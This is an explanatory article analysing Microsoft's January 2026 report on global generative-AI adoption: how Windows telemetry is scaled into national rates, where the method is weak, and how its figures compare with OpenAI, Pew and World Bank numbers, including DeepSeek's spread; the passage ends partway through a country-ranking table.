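# Microsoft's January 2026 report on global AI adoption and the spread of DeepSeek in developing countries

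## What did Microsoft report in January 2026?

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published on 8 January 2026, estimates how many people in 147 economies use generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. By its estimate, 16.3% of the world's working-age population used such a product in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. The share was 24.7% in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 14.1% in the Global South. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share at 64.0%, followed by Singapore at 60.9%. The report also discusses DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose free chatbot had gained large shares of use in countries where American AI services are weak or absent.

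Norway was third at 46.4%, far behind the top two, followed by Ireland, France and Spain. The United States, which Microsoft describes as the leader in both AI infrastructure and the most advanced models, ranked 24th at 28.3%, down one place from six months earlier. South Korea climbed the most, from 25th to 18th. Cambodia was last at 5.1%. Use fell in only two of the 147 economies, Jamaica and Ukraine, by 0.1 percentage points in each.

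The "widening digital divide" in the report's subtitle refers to a difference in how fast adoption grew. Between the first and second halves of 2025, adoption rose by 1.8 percentage points in the Global North and 1.0 in the Global South, widening the gap from 9.8 points to 10.6. Percentage points differ from relative growth, so a rise from 10% to 12% is 2 points but a 20% relative increase. Microsoft's statement that adoption in the North grew nearly twice as fast is true in percentage points, but relative to where each group started, the two grew at almost the same rate.

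Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek's share of AI chatbot use was highest in China, at 89%. DeepSeek also had large shares in Belarus, Cuba, Russia and Iran, and its use was growing in Africa. Microsoft calls these figures "market share". A large share can still mean few DeepSeek users in a country where few people use any chatbot.

### The publisher and the later editions

The report came from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. The company calls the institute its flagship think tank in *AI Diffusion Report*, a notice about an earlier publication in the series. The numbers come from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, whose researchers explain their method in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, a technical paper by Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025). Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, is one of the paper's five authors and also heads the institute, according to Campus Technology's *Global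 AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026).

The estimates are based on usage data that Windows devices send to Microsoft unless the user opts out. Microsoft counts visits to AI services on those devices, then scales the result up to cover phones, other computers and people who have no computer. The services it counts include ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and its own assistant, Copilot, so Microsoft is measuring a market in which it competes. The data behind its 2026 estimates can be downloaded, but the underlying usage records are proprietary, so outsiders cannot reproduce the figures from scratch.

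The January report was the second in its series. The first, which Microsoft introduced in *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025), had three indices: where the most advanced AI comes from, the infrastructure to run it, and how widely people use it. The January report continued the usage figures, and the series became quarterly in 2026. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) appeared in May, and the latest edition, for the second quarter, followed on 21 September. The second-quarter figures cited here come from two news reports, a summary by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) and *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) from China's 凤凰网.

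| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | January 2026 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | January 2026 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | May 2026 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | September 2026 |

The two news reports agree on every figure in the last row but differ on the Emirates. RYT9 gives 73.3% for the second quarter, as does the headline of an article in the Emirati newspaper البيان, *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). 凤凰网 gives 70.1%, the previous quarter's figure, so 73.3% is almost certainly right. The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0%.

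### Which people the percentages count

Microsoft calls its measure "AI User Share" in the technical paper and mostly "AI diffusion" in its public reports. Both terms mean the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once during the period measured. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) describes the September figures as a count of daily AI users, a much stronger claim than Microsoft makes.

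The January report is inconsistent about which population its 16.3% figure for generative AI use covers. In some places it refers to "the world's population", or "roughly one in six people worldwide", and in others to the working-age population. Only the working-age version fits the method. Misra and colleagues use the number of people aged 15 to 64, taken mainly from the World Bank, both as the denominator for the adoption rate and to convert that rate into a number of users. They say they chose this age band because it is standard in international statistics, because children and older adults are less likely to use AI tools regularly, and because the telemetry comes from PCs and tablets, which people mostly use for work. They also cite a Pew Research Center survey in which only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT.

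The 16.3% refers to the working-age population, the roughly 5.3 billion people between 15 and 64, which gives about 860 million users. Mistakenly applying it to the whole world population of about 8.2 billion gives some 1.3 billion. The larger number looks plausible partly because Microsoft had stated in its notice of the earlier report that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools. But that total counted everyone who had tried one over nearly three years, while the January figure covers use within half a year.

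By May, Microsoft had mostly corrected this. The first-quarter edition defines the measure by age and restates the 16.3% as a share of the working-age population. But Microsoft still writes at one point that 27.5% of "the population in the Global North" used generative AI, and a chart on the same page shows that number beneath the shares of people with electricity and internet access, which are percentages of the total population.

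Misra and colleagues also calculate AI use as a share of the connected population, meaning the people in a country who use the internet. If half of a country's people are online and 10% of all its people use AI, the share among the connected population is 20%. This second measure helps separate people who cannot reach AI services from people who can but do not use them. None of the headline figures use it.

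One more feature of the country list is easy to miss. Nigeria, Ghana and ten other West African countries all have exactly 9.3% in the January report. These are pooled estimates. Where a country has fewer than 2 million people, or too little traffic for a reliable figure of its own, the lab combines its data with those of its neighbours where it can and gives the whole group one number. The list therefore has 147 entries but rather fewer independent measurements. (Microsoft writes "economies" because some entries, such as French Guiana, are territories with their own statistics and not states.)

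### Which months the percentages cover

The January report compares the first and second halves of 2025. The Associated Press gave 15.1% as the figure for the previous three months, but in the report it is the figure for the first half of the year. The mistake may have started with Microsoft, which writes in a passage on South Korea that the country climbed seven places "in just three months", although the ranking compares half-years. A chart in the same passage also gives the wrong period for its data. Its heading is "AI User Base Growth H1 2025 to H2 2025" and its figure for South Korea is 81.4%, but the country's rise between those periods, from 25.9% to 30.7%, is less than a fifth. The text correctly gives October 2024 as the starting point for the 81.4% figure.

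A press release from the Swiss office of Microsoft (2026) dates both the 16.3% figure and Switzerland's 34.8% to "Q4 2025". The January report gives the same numbers for the whole second half of the year. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the country figures, also dates them to the second half.

That label is better supported, but the Swiss one may not be simply an error. In the January report, Microsoft also describes the Emirates' 64.0% as the position "at the end of 2025". The world map in the May edition is dated March 2026, and a chart in that edition comparing Japan with the world plots three-month averages. Each published figure may therefore be an average of the last three months of its period. Microsoft does not confirm or rule this out in either edition.

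Whether growth in AI use slowed in 2026 depends on which period the 16.3% figure covers. If it covers the fourth quarter of 2025, use rose by 1.5 points in the next quarter and by 1.0 in the quarter after that, which would be a slowdown. If it is an average for July to December, the middle of that period is four and a half months before the middle of the first quarter of 2026. The 1.5-point rise then works out to about 1.0 point per quarter, the same as in the following quarter, so growth would not have slowed.

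The starting figure is also imprecise, because "first half of 2025" is only an approximate label. The 30 highest country values for that period match those in the technical paper to the decimal, and Misra and colleagues write that, unless they state otherwise, they pool data going back to late 2024 to smooth out seasonal swings. The finding that use rose still holds, since each edition has a higher figure than the last, but the size of any single increase in the table is less reliable than the direction.

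### Global North and Global South

Neither the January report nor the May edition lists the countries in the Global North or the Global South. RYT9 describes the Global North as wealthy industrial countries, such as the United States, South Korea, Japan, Israel and New Zealand. It describes the Global South as developing countries, usually with lower incomes, including most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. These descriptions leave many places unassigned, including the rich Gulf states, Singapore and China. China has more working-age people than North America and the European Union combined.

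Microsoft's own percentages are enough to work out where China must be. The world figure is an average of the two groups, weighted by their working-age populations. If *n* is the North's part of the world's working-age people, then for the second half of 2025

24.7*n* + 14.1(1 − *n*) = 16.3

and *n* is about 0.21. The other three periods in the table give between 0.20 and 0.21. The Global North therefore holds about a fifth of the world's working-age people. China alone has somewhat less than a fifth, so a Global North with China in it would have almost no room left for the United States, Europe and Japan. Microsoft must count China in the South.

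This is an inference, but the margin is wide enough that rounding in the published figures could not change it. It implies that China makes up between a fifth and a quarter of the Global South's working-age population and so weighs heavily in the group's average. China's own figure for late 2025 is 16.3%, the same as the world's and about 2 points above the South's published average of 14.1%, so the average for the rest of the South must be a little below that. This is also uncertain because Misra and colleagues warn that their telemetry is limited in Russia, Iran and part of China.

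### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started it in 2023 with the fund's backing. It became known around the world in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through problems in writing before answering and that came close to the best American systems of the time. Misra and colleagues note that within days DeepSeek's assistant overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American app store, and they credit the launch with a sharp rise in AI use worldwide.

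People use the name DeepSeek for both a chatbot and a model. The chatbot is a free website and phone app that runs on DeepSeek's own computers, so the questions people type go to the company. DeepSeek also published the weights of its R1 model, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The weights are under the MIT License, which lets anyone download, change and resell them. A university or business with suitable hardware can run R1 on its own machines without sending anything to DeepSeek.

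Microsoft calls DeepSeek's R1 "open-source", but "open-weight" is more exact because DeepSeek released the trained parameters without the training data. Microsoft's figures are also limited in what they can cover. Its telemetry picks up visits to AI services, and people can run R1's weights on a private server or use them through another company's app without visiting DeepSeek.

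## How does Microsoft turn Windows usage data into national adoption rates?

Microsoft puts the number of Windows devices behind its estimates at over 1 billion, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). To get from those devices to a national figure, Misra and colleagues multiply three numbers:

AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile scaling factor

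Only the share of Microsoft users who use AI comes from observing AI use. The other two numbers are estimates of how common computers (including tablets) are and how much people use phones instead. The full calculation has several more steps. As an example, suppose a country has 10 million people of working age and 400,000 active Windows computers, each with one user. All the numbers for this country, and the world averages used with them, are invented.

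### Counting AI users on Windows

Misra and colleagues look for visits to 19 AI services. Most are international: ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, Perplexity, Mistral, DeepSeek, the role-play site Character.ai, the image generator Midjourney and the tutoring tool Khanmigo. The rest each serve mainly one country. Alice, GigaChat and the NanoSemantics assistant are Russian, CLOVA X is South Korean, and ERNIE Bot, Tongyi Qianwen and Xiaowei are Chinese.

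The list leaves out Doubao, a popular chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, and this omission affects DeepSeek's apparent share in China. It also leaves out the AI answers that search engines show above ordinary results. The paper's appendix gives only product names, so it is unclear whether opening Copilot inside Windows or Word counts as a visit. Windows comes with Copilot, and some people open it by accident, so counting those visits could affect the totals.

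A single visit counts the same as daily use, as Our World in Data points out.

Misra and colleagues include only people with at least 90 minutes of use a month, or about 3 minutes a day, counting all the activity Microsoft observes and not just time spent on AI. They exclude people below this level because many of them do most of their browsing on another device, so Microsoft would miss their AI use. Including them would make the national figure too low.

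In the example, 120,000 of the 400,000 Windows users (30%) share their data with Microsoft. Microsoft excludes the 40,000 of them who used their computers for less than 90 minutes. That leaves 80,000, of whom 12,800 (16%) visited an AI service. If 5% of the excluded users had also visited one, including them would have lowered the share to 12.3%.

The minimum probably pushes the estimates up. Misra and colleagues describe no minimum for the count of computers they use in a later step. If there is none, they are applying regular users' AI habits to light users' computers too. Some light users use AI on their phones, but the method has a separate step for phones.

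### Countries where few people share data

Many Windows users do not opt out of sending telemetry, Microsoft's Juan Lavista Ferres said in Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). But this varies a lot by country. Misra and colleagues write that the vast majority opt out in parts of Europe, and that the users who still send data may not be typical.

Their solution is to mix the country's own figure with the global average. If *a* is the share of the country's users who send data and *A* is the average share worldwide, then for any country where *a* is below *A*

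adjusted share = (*a*/*A*) × country's share + (1 − *a*/*A*) × global average

When *a* is above *A*, Microsoft keeps the country's own figure. The global average here is the AI share among Windows users, not the 15% or 16% of the working-age population reported in the headlines.

Suppose 60% of Windows users worldwide send data and 24% of them use AI. The example country's 30% is half the worldwide rate, so its own AI share of 16% gets half the weight and the worldwide 24% gets the other half. The adjusted share is 20%.

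Misra and colleagues pull national estimates toward the global average according to the percentage of users who send data. Statisticians usually base this kind of adjustment on the amount of data instead. A country with 30 million Windows users and a 10% opt-in rate still supplies data on 3 million people, which is plenty for a precise estimate. But those 3 million may not be representative of the country's users, and mixing in the global average only helps if the country happens to resemble the world. The adjustment makes estimates too low for countries where AI use is actually far above average and too high for those where it is far below.

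Blending in the global average also means that a country's figure can rise without any change there, because the global average has risen. Misra and colleagues do not publish the opt-in rates, so the size of this effect for any real country is unknown. If Germany's opt-in rate were 10% and the world's were 60%, the global average would have five-sixths of the weight in the AI share for German Windows users.

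### Estimating how many people have a computer

Misra and colleagues next calculate the number of computers and tablets per working-age person. They divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of the computer and tablet market, which they get from the web analytics company StatCounter, to find the total number of devices. They then divide that total by the working-age population. In the example, Windows has 80% of the market, so 400,000 Windows devices imply 500,000 devices in all, or 0.05 per working-age person.

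They do not use this ratio directly, because it can be above 1 in rich countries. They rescale it:

device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) / (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

The country with the fewest devices per person gets a factor of 0.1, and a country at the 90th percentile of devices per person gets 1. If the example country has the fewest devices per person, its factor is 0.1. Multiplying that by the 20% of Windows users who use AI gives 2% of the working-age population using AI on a computer.

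Misra and colleagues chose the 0.1 rather than measuring it. Without it, the lowest country would have a factor of zero and therefore no AI users, and they say that other countries with few computers would get unrealistically low estimates. The choice is reasonable, but it matters most in the countries with the least data. The example country has 0.05 devices per person, which the formula doubles to 0.1. If it had 0.02, and this was still the lowest ratio, the formula would multiply it by five.

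As written, the formula also gives about a tenth of countries a factor above 1, which makes no sense as a share of people with a computer. Misra and colleagues call the 90th percentile a cap, but their formula doesn't include one. They may set any factor above 1 to 1 in a step they don't describe.

The device factor is relative, so a country's factor falls if the 90th-percentile country gets more computers, even if its own people have as many as before. The factor also counts devices, not people. Someone with a laptop at work and a tablet at home counts twice, while ten people who share a computer in an internet café count as one. Sharing is more common in poor countries, so the 0.1 may partly make up for the people the device count misses.

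### Adding phones

The calculation so far covers only computers. To add phones, Misra and colleagues use StatCounter's estimate of the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country. In the example, mobile traffic is three times desktop traffic, so they multiply the 2% by three to get 6% of the population using AI on a phone.

Some people use AI on both, so adding 2% and 6% would count them twice. Misra and colleagues assume that using AI on a computer makes a person neither more nor less likely to use it on a phone. If so, the share who do both is 2% of 6%, or 0.12%, and the final figure is

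2% + 6% − 0.12% = 7.88%

That is about 788,000 people. Microsoft observed 12,800 AI users in the example country, so each represents roughly 62 people in the estimate.

Misra and colleagues estimate numbers of users from StatCounter's ratio, which measures traffic, and three times as much traffic does not have to mean three times as many users. They also assume that AI use is divided between phones and computers as web use in general is, and that people behave similarly on both. They acknowledge that these assumptions are difficult to check. If people prefer a keyboard for long questions, the method will overestimate the number of AI users in countries where most browsing is on phones. It could also underestimate AI use if many people use AI only through a phone app.

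Misra and colleagues also limit the effect of extreme ratios by replacing any ratio more than 1.8 times its regional average with that average. They chose 1.8 because it corresponds to roughly the top tenth of countries. Because they replace these ratios instead of capping them at the threshold, a small increase in a country's ratio can sharply lower its estimate. If the average in the example country's region is 2, the threshold is 3.6. A ratio of 3.5 would be kept and give a final figure of 8.9%, while a ratio of 3.7 would be replaced with 2 and give 5.9%. Slightly more phone browsing would therefore reduce the country's estimated number of AI users by about a third.

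### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change to the example | AI User Share |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9% |
| Keep people with less than 90 minutes of use | 7.2% |
| Use only the country's own data, without the global average | 6.3% |
| Use the real 0.05 devices per person instead of 0.1 | 4.0% |
| Halve the mobile ratio, from 3 to 1.5 | 4.9% |
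| Double the mobile ratio, from 3 to 6 | 13.8% |
| Nobody uses AI on both a computer and a phone | 8.0% |
| Everyone who uses AI on a computer also uses it on a phone | 6.0% |

For a given percentage change, the device factor and the share of Windows users who use AI have the largest effect on the estimate, and their effects are equal because the two are multiplied together. Halving either one lowers the estimate by 3.9 points, compared with 2.9 for halving the mobile ratio, and doubling either one would raise it to 15.5%. Microsoft has data on what Windows users do, but the device factor for the poorest countries is mostly a number the researchers picked.

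Overlap matters little in this example, but much more where AI use is high. For a rich country with a device factor of 1 and equal mobile and desktop traffic, where 30% of Windows users use AI, the method gives 51%. If the same people were using AI on their computers and their phones, the true figure would be 30%. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, as some people use AI only at work and others only on their phones. Misra and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that real overlap is probably larger than they assume, so they expect a slight overestimate. The overestimate may be more than slight for the countries at the top of the ranking.

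A change in the mobile ratio can also affect the reported growth in adoption. If the ratio rose from 3 to 3.3 in the example country and nothing else changed, the estimate would rise from 7.9% to 8.5%. This 0.6-point increase is half of what Microsoft reported for the world between the two halves of 2025. The lab has not made public whether it updates the ratio for each edition or keeps it fixed.

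### Pooled estimates

Countries that are too small or have too little data share a pooled estimate with their neighbours. Misra and colleagues give East Africa as an example. In their paper, Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda all have an AI User Share of 6.37%. Ethiopia has over 100 million people, so it is pooled because it has too little data. Kenya and Rwanda have enough traffic for their own estimates, 7.83% and 6.05%.

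Countries in a group must differ in how many computers and phones they have, yet their final figures are identical to two decimal places. The lab must therefore be pooling the device numbers as well as the share of Windows users who use AI. Countries that supply more data probably have more influence on the result, so the figure could be about right for the group as a whole but quite wrong for its smaller members.

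Misra and colleagues calculate separate estimates for 111 of the 147 economies. The other 36 are in six groups, which can be identified from the matching figures in Microsoft's January report:

| Group | Economies | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 12 | 9.3% |
| East Africa | 8 | 6.8% |
| Central Africa | 5 | 7.8% |
| Angola, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique | 4 | 9.7% |
| Venezuela, Guyana, Suriname, French Guiana | 4 | 9.0% |
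| Afghanistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan | 3 | 5.6% |

The ranking of 147 economies therefore contains 117 separate estimates, because 36 economies, 29 of them in Africa, share pooled estimates. The technical paper marks each pooled country with a dagger, but the country list in the January report does not. That list shows AI use rising by 0.4 points in six months in Burundi and in the seven other East African countries, and readers can't tell from it that all eight figures come from one measurement.

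Pooling also makes comparisons with other national statistics unreliable. Guyana, an oil producer with a GDP per person of about $21,000, has the same AI figure as Venezuela. Afghanistan's figure in the paper is 5.15% of working-age people. Because few Afghans are online, this equals 30.75% of the connected population, higher than Germany's 28.23%. Misra and colleagues leave pooled countries out of their analysis of internet users but still include the numbers in their table.

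Microsoft pools data across months as well as countries, which can hide rapid change. On a three-month average, it finds that China's adoption rate rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek's launch, or about 195 million users. Its country table puts China at 15.4%, presumably because the table also includes data from before the launch. But the January report gives China 16.3% for the second half of 2025, which is also well below 20%. Either AI use in China fell or the later figure also includes older months. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference.

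### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Misra and colleagues' data come from Windows, mostly on computers, so they have to assume that Microsoft's users behave like everyone else. They acknowledge that this is the method's main weakness and that the assumption "may not always hold true". They suggest adding data from companies that measure app use and web traffic, such as Sensor Tower and Similarweb. These data would be particularly useful for phones, where the method currently has no observations of AI use.

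The researchers defend the mobile step by saying that it does not change the trends they see on computers. That is correct, but the published figures and rankings include phones, so they still depend on the step. The researchers also argue that their results broadly agree with other AI indices and with Google searches for ChatGPT. How much this agreement supports the results depends on how good those comparisons are. Microsoft is more modest in the January report, where it calls the measure imperfect but the strongest available for comparing countries.

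Misra and colleagues make no specific correction for their limited telemetry in Russia, Iran and part of China. The table gives Russia and Iran their own estimates, to two decimal places like the others, although a country with little data might have been pooled.

Many people in these countries also use a VPN, which routes their internet traffic through another country, to reach AI services that are otherwise unavailable. AIport's *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility* argues that their activity then appears to come from abroad, which lowers the figure for their own country. This is plausible, but a VPN would mislead Microsoft only if it locates users by internet address rather than by the region set on their device. The technical paper does not specify which it uses.

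### The link with national income

AI User Share is calculated partly from computers per person, which is higher in richer countries, so some of its correlation with GDP per person comes from the formula rather than from differences in AI use. Misra and colleagues do not discuss this limitation. They find a correlation of 0.83, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two measures rank countries in exactly the same order, and take it as evidence that economic factors influence how technology spreads.

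Consider a rich country where 20% of Windows users use AI, the same share as in the example country. If its device factor is 1 and its mobile and desktop traffic are equal, its AI User Share is 36%, compared with 7.9% for the poor country. The 28-point gap comes entirely from the adjustments for devices and phones.

This doesn't make the estimates wrong, because people without a computer or a phone can't use a chatbot, and a measure of the whole population should reflect that. The 0.1 minimum and the poorest countries' higher mobile ratios also work in the opposite direction, by raising those countries' figures. But the correlation can't show whether people in richer countries are keener on AI once they have a device. That would require comparing income with the AI share among Windows users alone, which Misra and colleagues do not publish.

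### What changed in 2026

Microsoft appears to have kept the same method for estimating national rates. Its first-quarter edition and the accompanying blog post, *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), both cite the November 2025 paper as the basis of the figures. The late-2025 figures for the leading 25 countries are also unchanged from the January report, and a new formula would normally have meant recalculating them. The second-quarter edition still covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost, and uses the same definition of working age, according to RYT9.

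Microsoft has not published a new list of the AI services it counts. When Our World in Data updated its page in April 2026, it listed the same 19 services as the original paper. But new services appear all the time, and Microsoft could have added some without announcing it. If so, part of the reported growth in 2026 would come from counting more services.

The public dataset did change: Microsoft added a file of first-quarter country estimates to its page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

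Microsoft writes in the January and May editions of its public report that it adjusts the figures for "internet penetration", the share of people who are online, but the formula in the paper has no such term. Misra and colleagues use internet access only for their separate measure of AI use among the connected population. Microsoft may be describing the device and mobile steps loosely, or it may have added an adjustment that it has not documented.

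The lab published a new method in May 2026 for a different purpose. In *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate AI use in 3,143 American counties and similar areas. They keep the 90-minute minimum, though they now describe it as a way to remove passing visitors and bots. They handle sparse data differently, using a statistical model that combines a county's own data with those of nearby counties, the pattern in its state, the ages of its residents and how urban it is. The less data a county has, the more the model relies on the other information. The estimate for Phoenix's county comes mostly from its own users, while the estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 people, comes almost entirely from the other information.

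The county method has clear advantages over the one for countries. It does not give all small counties the same number, and it produces a margin of error for each county, which the country figures lack. Its phone adjustment is also better because it uses census data on how many people own smartphones and computers instead of web traffic. The lab could not easily do the same for 147 economies, many of which have no comparable survey.

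The county estimates can't be used to check the national one, however, because Misra and colleagues multiply them all by the same number so that their average equals the existing national estimate of about 31%. If the national estimate is too high, the county estimates will be too. They tested the model by removing one state at a time and predicting AI use in its counties from the rest of the country. In large counties, these predictions differed from the full model's estimates by 2.0 points on average. They couldn't be compared with independent figures for AI use by county, because nobody has any.

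They are also more direct in this paper about who is missing from the data. They write that people who opt out of telemetry may differ from those who don't, and that the adjustments "cannot fully remove" the bias from relying on Microsoft's users.

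## Do other measurements agree with Microsoft's figures?

Misra and colleagues developed AI User Share because nobody had a consistent count of AI users across countries, so there is no exact equivalent to check it against. The nearest alternatives are companies' own user counts, estimates of web traffic, and surveys. These mostly agree with Microsoft's figures on which countries are adopting AI fastest, but they often rank countries differently and suggest that Microsoft's global total is too low.

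### OpenAI's user count

Microsoft's 18.8% for the second quarter of 2026 works out to about 1.0 billion people who used any of the AI services it counts at least once in those three months. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users for OpenAI alone. OpenAI's number should be well below Microsoft's, because a weekly count leaves out people who open ChatGPT once or twice a month, and a count for one company leaves out everyone who uses only Gemini or DeepSeek.

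Part of the difference is timing. On 28 July, four weeks after Microsoft's quarter ended, The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion weekly users. According to CTV News, it had reached 900 million in late February. The next 100 million therefore took about five months, and the 200 million after that took only two. Growth may have sped up, or OpenAI may now be counting users of its other products too, since it describes the 1.2 billion as its "collective" users.

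The table converts Microsoft's percentages into numbers of people and lists them beside OpenAI's weekly user figures. The OpenAI figures for 2025 come from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*.

| Period | Microsoft: users of any counted service | OpenAI: weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 800 million | 500 million (end of March) |
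| Second half of 2025 | 860 million | 700 million (August), 800 million (October) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 940 million | 900 million (late February) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.0 billion | almost 1 billion (late July) |

Microsoft's number is at least as high in every row, but the gap is too small. Microsoft counted 860 million AI users worldwide in late 2025, about 160 million of them in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. That leaves about 700 million in the rest of the world, fewer than the 800 million people who OpenAI said were using ChatGPT every week in October.

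Age explains little of this. OpenAI counts younger teenagers and pensioners, who are outside Microsoft's age range. But Misra and colleagues describe no step that removes them from the Windows data, so Microsoft's figure probably includes much of their use already. Even if it included none of their use, an eighth of ChatGPT's users would have to be outside the age range to bring 800 million down to 700 million. The two figures would then agree only if every AI user outside China used ChatGPT every week.

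OpenAI may also count some people twice in its total, for example if they have separate accounts for work and home. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement how it handles this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Phones are probably the main reason Microsoft's figures are lower than other measurements. Someone who uses ChatGPT only through its phone app isn't counted in the web traffic ratio that Microsoft uses to estimate phone use. This undercount would have to be large to explain the gap, because Microsoft's assumptions about light users and people with two devices probably push its estimates up.

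The two series also grew at very different rates. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by 80% between the end of March 2025 and late February 2026, while Microsoft's world figure rose by 18% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. More frequent use could explain some of the gap, since a person who goes from monthly to weekly use is new to OpenAI's count but not to Microsoft's. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), a World Bank working paper, found that monthly visits per ChatGPT user rose by 50% in the year to April 2025. But more frequent use can't explain why ChatGPT's weekly users almost caught up with Microsoft's count of people who used any AI service during a quarter. Microsoft's count probably misses more people now than it did in early 2025.

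Microsoft said in November 2025 that more than 1.2 billion people had used an AI tool at least once. If both that figure and the 800 million users in the first half of that year are right, about a third of the people who had tried AI did not use it in those six months. That is possible, but Microsoft's notice does not give a source for the 1.2 billion, so it is a weak check on the 800 million.

### Surveys

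The best survey to compare with Microsoft's early figures is Pew Research Center's survey of 5,123 American adults, conducted between 24 February and 2 March 2025. It found that 34% had used ChatGPT, according to the title of a Pew article that Liu and colleagues cite. Liu and colleagues' own estimates, for April 2025, use web traffic data from Semrush.

| Source | Who counts as a user | Share | Approximate number |
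|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, first half of 2025 | People aged 15 to 64 who used any of 19 services | 26.3% | 58 million |
| World Bank, April 2025 | Internet users who visited ChatGPT that month | 28.9% | 93 million |
| Pew, early 2025 | Adults who had ever used ChatGPT | 34% | 90 million |

Pew's figure includes people who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back, so it should be higher than Microsoft's. But it also includes people over 64, which lowers it, since only 6% of them had tried ChatGPT in Pew's earlier survey. Even if that share had doubled by 2025, about 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 must have tried ChatGPT for the average to reach 34%. For Microsoft's 26.3% to be right, more than a third of those who had tried it must have used no AI service in the first half of 2025. That seems like a lot for a period when use was rising quickly, even though some people do lose interest.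 Microsoft's estimate for the United States did not reach 33% until the second quarter of 2026, as 凤凰网 reported.

The World Bank's number is probably too high. It implies that as many Americans visited ChatGPT in a single month as had ever used it, judging by Pew's survey. The most likely explanation is that Semrush sometimes counts a person with a phone and a laptop as two visitors. The true number of American AI users in early 2025 was probably between 58 million and 93 million.

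Surveys would be most useful in poorer countries, where Microsoft has the least data, but Misra and colleagues note that comparable surveys are scarce outside the United States. One six-country survey that Liu and colleagues cite includes Argentina, but it took place online, so it missed people who are offline and can't show what share of the whole population uses AI.

### The World Bank's estimates for rich and poor countries

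Liu and colleagues follow visits to the 60 most popular generative AI websites, using Semrush's estimates of visits and visitors in each country. ChatGPT received 77% of these visits in April 2025, from about 555 million users. They calculate its users as a share of internet users:

| Countries, by the World Bank's income groups | Share of internet users | ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 24.3% | 320 million |
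| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% | 130 million |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% | 100 million |
| Low-income | 0.7% | 0.7 million |

China greatly lowers the figure for upper-middle-income countries, because it has over a billion internet users and few of them use ChatGPT. Without China, the share would be roughly 11%.

Both sources show much higher rates of use in rich countries, but the gap is far larger in the World Bank's data. Microsoft's percentages for the first half of 2025 imply about 250 million AI users in the Global North and 550 million in the Global South. The World Bank reports 320 million ChatGPT users in high-income countries, which mostly match the Global North, and 230 million everywhere else. Microsoft's figures therefore imply fewer users of all AI services in rich countries than the World Bank reports for ChatGPT alone. For the rest of the world, they imply more than twice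 as many users as the World Bank reports, and China accounts for only about 150 million of Microsoft's 550 million.

The measurements disagree most in the poorest countries. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than 50 million working-age people, so Microsoft's adoption rate of 7.04% would mean at least 3.5 million AI users. That is five times the World Bank's total for ChatGPT users in all low-income countries.

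Errors in each source could explain this. Microsoft's minimum device factor and its pooled estimate for Congo could both make its numbers for poor countries too high. Semrush only partly covers phone apps, which are especially important where few people have a computer. It may also count people in rich countries twice because they own more devices. So the real gap between rich and poor countries is probably larger than in Microsoft's data and smaller than in the World Bank's.

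This also affects one of Misra and colleagues' conclusions. They find that in the 15 countries with the lowest internet access, among those with their own estimates, an average of 23% of the connected population uses AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. They infer that the main barrier in these 15 countries is access, not a lack of demand. In the World Bank's data, however, people in poorer countries are much less likely to use ChatGPT even when they are online.

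The 23% is probably also too high because Misra and colleagues divide the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI by the share of the whole population, including children, with internet access. In a country where many young children are offline, internet access is more common among working-age people than in the whole population, so the calculation overstates AI use among working-age internet users.

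### Country rankings

Singapore, Norway, Ireland and New Zealand have high rates of use in both sources. Other countries are in very different positions.

| Country | Microsoft, share of people aged 15 to 64 | World Bank, ChatGPT users as share of internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | 75.2% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 39.2% |
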